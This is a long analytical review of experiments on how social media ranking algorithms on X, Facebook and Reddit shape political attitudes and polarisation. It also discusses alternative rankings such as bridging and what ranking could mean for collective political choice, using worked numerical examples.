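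The result for switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people, all of whom had deliberately left X's default feed before the study. They were slightly older than the other participants, and more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample so that the two kinds of user matched on such traits. But a survey can't measure everything that leads someone to reject an algorithm. For example, people who want more control over what they read might also react more strongly when they lose it.

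The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Ramón Salaverría, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says people already inclined to the right moved further right. This would probably widen the gap between the parties on these issues, even though feelings towards the parties stayed the same.

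### What the algorithm added to people's feeds

To find out what could have moved opinion, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each participant's ranked and chronological feeds, which yielded about 268,500 posts from each kind of feed. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts by politics and type of account, and human annotators checked the labels.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
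|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common in the ranked feed because far more participants were Democrats than Republicans. The conservative share of the political posts people saw rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This is a mild tilt, and these results give little support to the idea that X in 2023 showed people mainly right-wing posts.

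The largest political change was the loss of news. Entertainment accounts filled more of the gap than activists did, gaining about 9 percentage points compared with 6. Celia Díaz Catalán, another of the experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says that the algorithm silences traditional media and more radical voices fill the void. Someone who used to learn about the Trump investigations from a news agency might now hear about them mainly from people campaigning for or against Trump.

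Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average and about five times as many comments. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome therefore interprets the shift in opinion as a by-product of the competition for attention. In his view, X's system promoted whatever drew engagement, and in the United States in 2023 that content happened to be somewhat more conservative. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate preference by X's owner, since both would produce the same feed.

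### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the asymmetry comes from whom people follow. When users follow activists they found through the ranked feed, those activists also appear in their chronological feed. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows the accounts it promoted, so switching it off removes much less content than switching it on added.

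Three findings support this. Among participants who shared their account names, those who had the algorithm switched on began following more conservative activists (0.18 SD, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.32), while switching it off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed. In the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than for those who had stayed chronological. No such difference existed before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off for long-standing users did not significantly change the share of conservative posts in their feeds.

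Users' own choices also affected which accounts gained followers. The algorithm gave liberal activists about as much extra space as conservative ones, but only the conservative activists gained followers, a difference that the ranking alone does not explain.

The evidence on feeds at the end of the study is also thin, because only 599 people ran the extension then, and perhaps 150 of them had started on the chronological feed. The researchers also did not show that the people who followed new activists were the same people whose opinions changed.

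Each participant received a single assignment, so no one had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) still reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, likewise writes that the new follows endured "even after switching back". Both present an inference as an observation. The inference is reasonable for follows, because people rarely unfollow accounts in bulk, but the opinions may not last. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, switch it off for seven more, and survey people at the end of each period.

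In the first table, the switched-on group gave almost the same answers after seven weeks on the algorithm as people who had used it all along. On Zelensky, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. If the algorithm caused the original gap between the two kinds of user, nearly all of its effect appeared within weeks, and years of exposure would add little. If the groups differed for other reasons, such as education, the match is a coincidence. The first explanation fits the proposed mechanism well, but it weakens the case that the experiment captured only the start of a much larger shift.

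### Whether this explains the results from Facebook

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain the null results from Meta's platforms. Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off, among people who had used ranked feeds for years, and switching it off had no effect on X either. The mechanism would also explain why leaving a platform can affect political attitudes when switching off its ranking does not, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they followed.

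But much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when they are compared outcome by outcome. Neither found an effect on affective polarisation, and on X this held whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Only the shift in issue opinion on X has no counterpart on Facebook. Guess and colleagues measured issue polarisation, which would not change if Democrats and Republicans moved equally far to the right.

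Switching off the algorithm also changed feeds differently on the two platforms. Facebook's chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed. On X, the chronological feed contained less political content, with more posts from news organisations and fewer from activists. Treatments this different could both leave opinions unchanged for unrelated reasons.

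The mechanism probably had less opportunity to operate on Facebook, because it requires a feed that shows people political accounts they do not yet follow. X's ranked feed does this constantly, and about half of its posts in the study were political. Facebook's feed in 2020 consisted mostly of posts from friends, pages and groups that users had already chosen, and few of those posts were political. Reshared posts were one way that material from strangers could reach the feed, and removing them for three months had no detectable effect on attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues also found that results did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook. If early exposure had a lasting effect, one might expect newer users to react differently, though few of the participants can have been real newcomers.

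The experiments also ran at different points in the election cycle. The Facebook experiments ran during an unusually heated American election, when most people had firm views and Meta was intervening in its own feed. The X experiment took place more than a year before the next election, and its questions covered news that was still developing. Opinions on a new criminal case may be easier to change than feelings about a party someone has disliked for decades.

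A lasting effect of first exposure to the algorithm is thus a plausible explanation for the asymmetry on X, but it hasn't been tested on Facebook. Meta could test it by giving new users a chronological feed, switching ranking on for a random half of them, and comparing how opinions changed in the two groups. Quattrociocchi considers the results from X and Meta complementary, which seems right because the researchers asked different questions about different feeds. Widmer told Dolan that readers should not assume every algorithm has the effects seen on X, or that the same effects would appear at another time. X has since rewritten its ranking system, so the result there describes the algorithm it used in 2023.

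### What changing one person's feed cannot show

Like a platform's own A/B tests, these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users, so they do not measure effects that the treatment and control groups share. Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of about 11,700 of the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month, or roughly one user in 20,000.

Let Y(own, others) be someone's attitude given the feed they have and the feed everyone else has. The chronological-feed experiment measured

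Y(chronological, ranked) − Y(ranked, ranked)

while a law that required chronological feeds would produce

Y(chronological, chronological) − Y(ranked, ranked)

Suppose ranking widens a woman's feeling-thermometer gap by half a point through what she reads herself, and by 2 more points through friends who have become angrier because of their own feeds. Switching her feed alone narrows the gap by 0.5 points. Switching everyone's would narrow it by 2.5. The experiment would be correct and would still miss four-fifths of the effect. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio.)

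Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had shared after reading ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues add that the Facebook experiment could not measure changes in what people write.

The effects that the experiment missed would not necessarily make ranking look worse. Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources. If everyone had used it, people might have passed more falsehoods on to each other, causing harm that the experiment did not detect.

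The most important indirect effects of X's algorithm may reach people who never use X. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo notes that journalists and political leaders are very active on X and bring topics from it into newspapers and parliaments. If the algorithm made immigration more prominent on X, and television news then covered it more, both groups in the experiment would have watched the same broadcasts, and comparing the groups would have missed the broadcasts' effect.

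## Experiments that replace the platform's ranking

Most experiments on Facebook and X compared the platform's own ranking with a chronological feed, and switching between the two changes many things at once. A ranking designed specifically to reduce hostility might do more to reduce affective polarisation. Because platforms rarely let outsiders test such a ranking, researchers have built their own and run them in users' browsers.

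### Changing the feed inside the browser

Researchers need a user's consent, but not the platform's, to reorder the posts that the user sees on X. They can do this with a browser extension, a small program that the user installs. When the user opens X on a computer, the web page requests posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the reply and sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model or another classifier scores them. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the page displays them as if that order had come from X.

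Scoring slows the feed, which might discourage people from using the site. The experiments therefore delay the control group's feed by the same amount.

An extension that only reorders posts can work only with the posts the platform sends, and X has already picked those largely for predicted engagement. To show other posts, researchers have to collect them themselves. Extensions also work only in browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, researcher Martin Saveski says that apps are technically harder to change but that his team is looking into it.

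### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes: animosity towards the other party's supporters, a wish to avoid them, social distrust, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, biased judgement of politicised facts, and support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw in their ordinary feeds.

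The study lasted ten days, with three days of the ordinary feed and then seven of the altered one. It had two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day far down the feed. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds. The table compares each treated group with its control group.

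| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| The same, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change of about 2 degrees after the study with roughly three years of change in American affective polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first experiment and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second. The estimates also exclude feelings towards people's own side.

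The final survey took place the day after the study ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were not detected in that survey. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the effects on attitudes might fade or might build up over time.

Adding 11 posts a day cooled people's feelings about as much as moving 85 posts down warmed them. The added posts may have been more extreme. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* describes them as fewer but more intense. Or the first few hostile posts of the day may cause most of the harm, in which case a platform would have to hide nearly all of them to get much benefit. The intervals are too wide to tell which explanation is right.

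The sample was more political than X's users in general, because the researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% politics and social issues. They told participants to use X only in the browser, so the extension should have reached nearly all of their activity on X. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

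The two versions of the paper seem to differ on how the calmer feed affected use of X. The earlier one found no significant change in time spent or in the rate at which people liked and shared posts. According to ScienceBlog, the published version reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged slightly more often with those they saw. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts as a group drew more than other posts. Some of the drop in activity may therefore have come from moving political posts down the feed, and a ranking that replaced hostile posts with calmer political ones might reduce activity less.

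One-sided recommendations, which need not be hostile, seem to have less effect than hostile content, at least over a short time. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tilted the video recommendations on a simulated version of YouTube and found only limited effects on polarization. A short experiment on an artificial site can't rule out slower effects on a real one, but the result fits the Facebook experiment in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect.

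### What bridging means

Moving hostile posts down leaves open what should replace them. Bridging favours content that people on opposing sides both value. One precise version gives each post the lower of its two approval ratings:

bridging score = min(approval among group A, approval among group B)

Suppose three posts compete for the top place in a feed, with these invented ratings from equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers:

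| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Bridging score | Readers who reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe at the right | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% | 12% |
| Jibe at the left | 5% | 75% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Report on hospital waiting times | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% | 3% |

The jibe at the right would come first in a feed ranked by replies or by average approval. Bridging puts the hospital report first because enthusiasm on one side can't make up for rejection on the other. The bridging score also doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If 70% of users were left-wing, average approval of the jibe at the right would rise to 59%, but its bridging score would still be 10%.

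The score measures approval, not accuracy or moderation, so a false rumour that both sides enjoy would score well, as would a picture of a puppy. Ranking systems therefore usually combine bridging with other rules, such as a requirement that the post be about public affairs.

The best-known use of the idea is Community Notes, X's system for adding user-written context to misleading posts. It favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has used a similar signal to rank comments.

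### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

That paper reports the largest test so far of alternative rankings run without a platform's help. Academics submitted proposals, a panel of judges helped select three, and the organisers added two of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Each participant saw one ranking throughout, and a control group saw the platforms' own.

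The organisers' two rankings used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. "Uprank Bridging" ordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. This is bridging in a looser sense, since it scores wording and doesn't measure anyone's approval. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used the formula

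score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a well-argued but insulting post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, and a polite one scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The first ranking puts the insulting post on top, by 0.5 to 0.3. The second puts the polite one on top, by 0.3 to 0.

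The other three rankings brought in new posts. "Diverse Approval" came closest to the strict definition of bridging. It replaced posts about public affairs with others that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find valuable. The model rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and the ranking used the lower rating. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. "Add News" filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 reliable outlets, on topics similar to those each person already saw.

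The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
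| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Affective polarisation here is an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. All five rankings lowered it, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40, but this change was not significant at the 5% level. Participants felt slightly warmer towards opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side.

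Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree change with a long-run rise in polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, which makes it equal to two and a half years of that rise. Boxell and colleagues estimate the rise in standard deviations, and by their estimate the change in the index equals about one year. The effect is small by either comparison. It is also compatible with the null results from Facebook in 2020, because those experiments could not rule out effects of about 0.03 SD.

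Generalised trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The study found no significant pooled effect on well-being, empathy with opponents, support for partisan violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve scores on a quiz about recent headlines.

### How far to trust the pooled results

The researchers planned from the start to pool the five rankings. Pooling gives a larger sample but answers the vague question of whether rankings designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation. The pooled result doesn't show which ranking to use, and the difference between the most and least effective ones, 0.033 SD, is well within what chance could produce.

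The study had ten primary outcomes, which increases the risk that one of them changes by chance. The fall in polarisation has a p-value of about 0.02, calculated from the published standard error, while a strict correction for ten outcomes would require a value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold, so the statistical evidence for it is stronger. But the project mainly set out to change polarisation, and all five estimates point in the same direction, so the strict correction may be too harsh.

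For time spent, the results for individual rankings are a better guide than the pooled figures. The pooled figures are almost identical to the supplement's estimates for the two Perspective rankings alone, while a simple average of all five rankings gives an increase on X of only 0.13 minutes a day. The other three rankings started about a month later, and the statistical model may have left them without comparable controls.

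Participants also received the treatment for less than the full six months. By the final survey in January, they had been using their new feeds for three to four months. The two Perspective rankings began on 6 September. The others began in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook, about a week before the first follow-up survey opened.

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 responded to the final survey. This dropout could have biased the comparison between groups if some rankings drove away more people than others, but Stray and colleagues found no sign of that. The one-week cut-off also came before anyone's feed changed, because all participants spent at least two weeks on the ordinary ranking first. The comparison therefore looks sound, but the people who stayed may differ from social media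 users in general. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The extension could not change feeds on phones. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, compared with an average of 44 minutes on X alone in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. That may be one reason the effect was smaller.

### Feeds weighted by users' own values

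In all these rankings, researchers decided which qualities to favour. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* lets users decide, with sliders that weight each of the 19 basic values in Schwartz's scale from −1 to 1. A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value, and the system multiplies these scores by the user's weights and adds them up, much as X does with predicted actions.

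Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5, and all other values a weight of zero. An appeal for volunteers that scores 5 for caring and 0 for achievement gets 5 points. A manager's post boasting about his team's success that scores 2 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 2 − 3 = −1 and goes near the bottom of her feed.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both made from posts that X had recommended to them. One kept X's order and the other ranked posts by a single value the person held strongly. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy varied widely by value and was 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

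In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Moving more than one slider made their feed harder to recognise later. People who moved one recognised it 73% of the time, compared with 61% for those who moved more, though moving many sliders was not clearly worse than moving a few.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings broadly matched their answers to a values questionnaire (an average correlation of 0.39). Their feeds mostly gained posts about concern for others and openness to change. The order of posts had almost no relation to X's, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.06, meaning the two feeds agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs. X had already picked every post in the pool, so the comparison covers only how it arranged them. This is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to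 see. The experiments also mainly tested whether people could recognise a value-ranked feed, not whether they would be happier with it after a month or feel differently about their opponents.

Sliders rely on people being able to state their values in the abstract. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, instead asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants had all said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they put together used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. They prioritised accuracy and variety but left room for entertainment, and they considered the invented person's social circumstances.

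Kim and colleagues used an invented person to discourage participants from giving answers that made them look good. But people often choose more virtuously for others than for themselves. Participants were also judging their own work. The researchers excluded four people whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted, so the study doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

### What lower animosity costs

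Among the Challenge's five rankings, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best trade-off. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a significant decline in user experience, and it increased time on X by about 16%. If that result holds up, X could have had both a calmer feed and more activity. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17% and did not detectably reduce polarisation. It relied on a language model's guesses about what each party would like, which the researchers had not systematically validated, so its failure is only weak evidence against bridging based on real people's ratings.

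On Facebook, the ranking that did so well on X cut time spent by 0.37 minutes a day, or nearly 7%, although the Challenge's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". A company that judges changes by A/B tests would probably reject the ranking on that figure alone. Some of the lost time may have moved to phones, which the extension could not record.

Add News reduced polarisation just as much but made people's reported experience worse. That measure includes a question about whether people had recently seen something "bad for the world", and people shown more news about wars and disasters may well say yes. Part of the decline may therefore reflect better information rather than a worse service. But the service may also have become worse, since both rankings that significantly worsened the experience inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.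 By contrast, the feed built from survey answers in the 2023 audit of Twitter reduced hostility without lowering users' ratings.

### If a whole platform switched

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then reach people's phones, their friends would pass on fewer hostile posts, and authors would have less to gain from writing them. Reaching phones is nearly certain to matter. If we guess that participants did half of their browsing on phones, and assume the effect grew in proportion, covering phones would double the pooled effect from 0.027 to 0.054 SD. That is still small, so a large benefit would have to come from changes in what people write and share, which no extension can measure.

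Authors might also adapt in ways that shrink the effect. The Challenge's classifiers scored only text, so they did not move pictures and videos without captions. If a platform demoted insulting words, some authors would put the insult in an image or switch to irony, and others would learn the compassionate phrases that the classifier scores highly. Real approval from readers on both sides is harder to fake than polite wording, which is a reason to base bridging on ratings. Some users who enjoy the fight might move to another platform, which would calm the remaining feed but might not reduce hostility in the country.

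In 2020, Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking. This is the closest thing to a platform-wide test, but the leaked documents don't show whether people disliked their political opponents less afterwards. Reddit could run a better test by randomly choosing whole communities to switch to a new ranking, because its users already gather in separate groups.

### Anger with good reason

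A ranking that demotes hostility may also demote people who have good reason to be angry. Perspective defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration towards people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. That covers both a troll's rant about immigrants and a father's post about the officials who ignored warnings before his daughter died. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation, one of the eight attitudes on X, can be a considered position that doesn't threaten democracy, such as the view that a civil-rights law should not be weakened to win the other party's votes.

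Classifiers also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which members of minority groups said that platforms had treated their posts as hate speech when they described racism or repeated the words used against them. Bridging based on approval can also disadvantage minorities, because a post about a small minority's complaint will score badly if either of the two camps dislikes hearing about it, however well founded the complaint is.

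Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the X experiment, stresses in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team removed no posts because of concerns about censorship. But people with the altered feed saw 91% fewer of the demoted posts, so for most readers and authors, demotion differed little from removal. The requirement that a post express at least four of eight attitudes before being demoted was a better safeguard, because an angry post about one official's misconduct would often express fewer. In the Challenge's formula, moral outrage has a weight of only −1/18, compared with −1/8 for a threat or an insult, so a furious but well-argued post could still rank fairly high.

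Defenders can fairly add that engagement-based ranking also selects among angry posts, favouring those that provoke the most replies, and that nobody designed it to be fair to victims of injustice. The objection is still a good reason to demote threats and contempt for whole groups of people rather than all anger. Researchers could check how well a ranking does this by having people from different groups label a sample of demoted posts as justified or unjustified anger, then comparing how often the ranking demotes each group's justified posts.

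## Arguments about the consequences for collective political choice

An election combines millions of separate choices into one decision that binds everybody, including people who don't use social media. Ranking could therefore harm the decision even if it barely changed the average user. Critics have given five main reasons to expect such harm, each based on different premises.

### Satisfied users and a worse electorate

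The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Republic.com* (2001), distinguished the choices people make as consumers from those they make as citizens. Someone may watch comedies every evening and still vote to fund public broadcasting, because she wants to live among people who know what the government is doing. Her viewing record shows only her taste for comedies. Sunstein argued that a democracy needs people to come across views they did not choose to see and to share some experiences, and that a market that served consumers perfectly would supply too little of both.

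Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one making the choice. The argument has three premises. What people read affects how they vote and how they treat their opponents. Their votes and conduct affect everyone else. And people choose what to read mainly for their own benefit, because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses little by being misinformed.

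Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 1,000 voters, and each can use an entertaining feed or an informative one. The entertaining feed gives its user 3 more units of benefit, but it makes that user's vote slightly worse, which harms every voter, including the user, by 0.01 units. Anyone who switched to the informative feed would lose 3 units and avoid only 0.01 units of harm, so nobody switches. But when all 1,000 use the entertaining feed, each gains 3 units and loses 10. Measuring users' preferences more accurately would not help, because each user does prefer the entertaining feed, whatever the others do. In their work on human values, Stray and colleagues make the more general point that attending only to individuals' well-being may leave society worse off.

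People chose partisan media long before recommender systems existed. In the mid-nineteenth century most American newspapers openly supported a party, and readers bought the ones they agreed with. This is good evidence that recommender systems did not create the problem. The externality argument depends only on the weaker claim that a feed ranked by engagement does more harm to others than another feed would.

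The evidence for that weaker claim is mixed. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the ranked feed contained more hostility than the chronological one, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. A newspaper reader who did not prefer a paper's selection could have bought a different paper. But when researchers moved people off ranked feeds on Facebook and X, those people did not come to dislike their opponents any less. Those experiments changed one person's feed at a time, so they could not measure the harm that users do to each other. Ranking by engagement plausibly adds to this harm, but nobody knows by how much.

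### Whether the majority gets the answer right

Some political questions have better and worse answers, such as which of two plans would reduce hospital waiting times. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that vote on such questions. If n voters (an odd number) decide independently between two options, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

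P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

Ranking could lower p by favouring falsehoods and reduce independence by showing everyone the same viral post. The table gives the probability that the majority is right. In the second row, there is a 30% chance that all voters follow one shared signal, which is right 55% of the time.

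| | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 55% of the time | 84% | Almost 100% |
| The same, with a 30% chance of a shared signal | 76% | 86.5% |
| Independent, each right 49% of the time | 42% | 2% |

The 76% figure is 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 55%. Adding voters cannot raise it above 86.5%, because in the 30% of cases where everybody copies the same post, the electorate is no more likely to be right than one person (55%).

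The theorem does not clearly count against personalised feeds. In a country that gets its news from two television channels, voters rely heavily on the same information, so if the channels are wrong, most voters are too. Personalised feeds could make people's errors more varied, so that more of them cancel out. That benefit shrinks if everyone in a political camp sees the same false story. By this measure, critics who fear that people no longer see the same news have the opposite worry from critics who fear that a few posts reach everybody.

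In the last row, with 10,001 voters, moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the majority's chance of being right from 2% to 98%. No one can measure the average accuracy of voters' judgements that finely, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what could go wrong than for predicting it. The experiments give little sign of a large fall in p. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, and removing reshared posts reduced their knowledge of the news.

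A deeper difficulty is that politics often involves conflicts of interest, with no right answer for the group as a whole. When tenants and landlords vote on rent control, both may understand their own interests correctly and still disagree. In 1986, the political scientist Nicholas Miller adapted the Condorcet jury theorem to such cases by asking whether voters correctly identify their own interests, and whether the interest shared by more voters then wins.

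Suppose 60 of 101 voters would gain from a measure and 41 would lose. If each voter judges their own interest correctly with probability 0.55, the measure passes about 58% of the time. At 0.75, it passes about 86% of the time. But if only those who would lose reach 0.75 and those who would gain stay at 0.55, it passes 6% of the time. When interests conflict, an information gap between the two sides can therefore hurt the majority more than if both sides were poorly informed. A feed that keeps landlords well informed but shows tenants mostly quarrels could cause a tenant majority to lose a vote without misleading anyone.

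Miller's version still doesn't cover disputes about values. Two people can agree on every fact about abortion and vote on opposite sides, and neither has made a mistake that better information would correct.

### Which issues count, and what others seem to think

Ranking can also change votes without changing anyone's knowledge or opinions. Suppose a voter thinks party A is better on health, by 4 points, and party B is better on immigration, by 5. If health makes up 60% of her decision and immigration 40%, A wins by 2.4 to 2.0. If her feed is full of posts about immigration for a month and the two issues come to count equally, B wins by 2.5 to 2.0, even though her views about both parties are the same.

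Researchers have studied how news coverage affects which issues people consider important, an effect called agenda-setting, since Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared coverage of the 1968 presidential campaign with the concerns of undecided voters in an American town. Switching on X's algorithm in 2023 similarly moved users' priorities towards issues that Republicans stress.

People also use their feeds to judge what others think. Suppose a fifth of users hold some view and post five times as often as everyone else. Their posts make up 56% of a chronological feed that draws on all users equally. If ranking doubles the exposure of each of those posts, their share rises to 71%, and a view held by one person in five appears to be widely shared.

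Alexander Stewart and colleagues tested how this could affect a vote in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019). In their game, players belonged to one of two parties of equal size. They earned most if their party won a large enough majority, less if the other party did, and least if neither did. Each player could see how certain other players intended to vote and change their vote until time ran out. Players who saw that their side was losing therefore had a reason to switch votes to avoid a deadlock.

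The name comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes its votes. The table shows how a network of 12 players, who each see five others, could have the same effect. This is a simplified example, not one of the paper's networks.

| Players | Party A members each one sees | Party B members each one sees | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 in party A | 3 | 2 | A |
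| 4 of the 6 in party B | 3 | 2 | Switch to A |
| The other 2 in party B | 0 | 5 | B |

Party A wins 10 to 2, even though the parties are the same size and the links can be arranged so that exactly five people see each player. The two players at the bottom see only allies, which wastes party B's influence on people who would have voted for it anyway.

In experiments with 2,520 people, Stewart and colleagues found that the shape of the network could swing the result in this way. A few "zealots", who never changed their votes, could also do this from the right positions. When both parties had such advantages, the group tended to end in deadlock. The researchers also found lopsided networks in online political discussions before American elections and among legislators who sponsored bills together.

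A recommender system could produce a lopsided network without anyone planning it, for instance by showing one side more of its opponents' posts because that side replies to them. The 2023 audit found this sort of imbalance on Twitter, where the ranking showed more of the other side's tweets only to left-leaning users. But those tweets were still far too small a share of the political tweets these users saw to convince them that they were in the minority.

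The game also gave players a reason to switch that most voters lack. Nobody pays citizens to reach a consensus, ballots are secret, and polls show people how a race stands whatever their feeds contain. The result therefore applies better to parliaments, where members need to build majorities, and to voters who want to avoid wasting a vote. Suppose A has 40% support, B 35% and C 25%, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If they know that C is third, enough of them may move to B to defeat A. If their feeds make C look like the stronger challenger, they stay with C, and A wins. Good polls would correct that impression in a presidential race, but many local contests have no polls.

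### Small shifts and close votes

Most measured effects of feeds on attitudes are small, but a small shift can decide a close vote. Suppose a fraction r of voters use a platform. Because of its ranking, a fraction a of these users switch from candidate B to candidate A, and a fraction b switch the other way. A's margin over B then changes by

2r(a − b)

The factor of 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the feed instead leads an abstainer to vote, the margin changes by only one vote.

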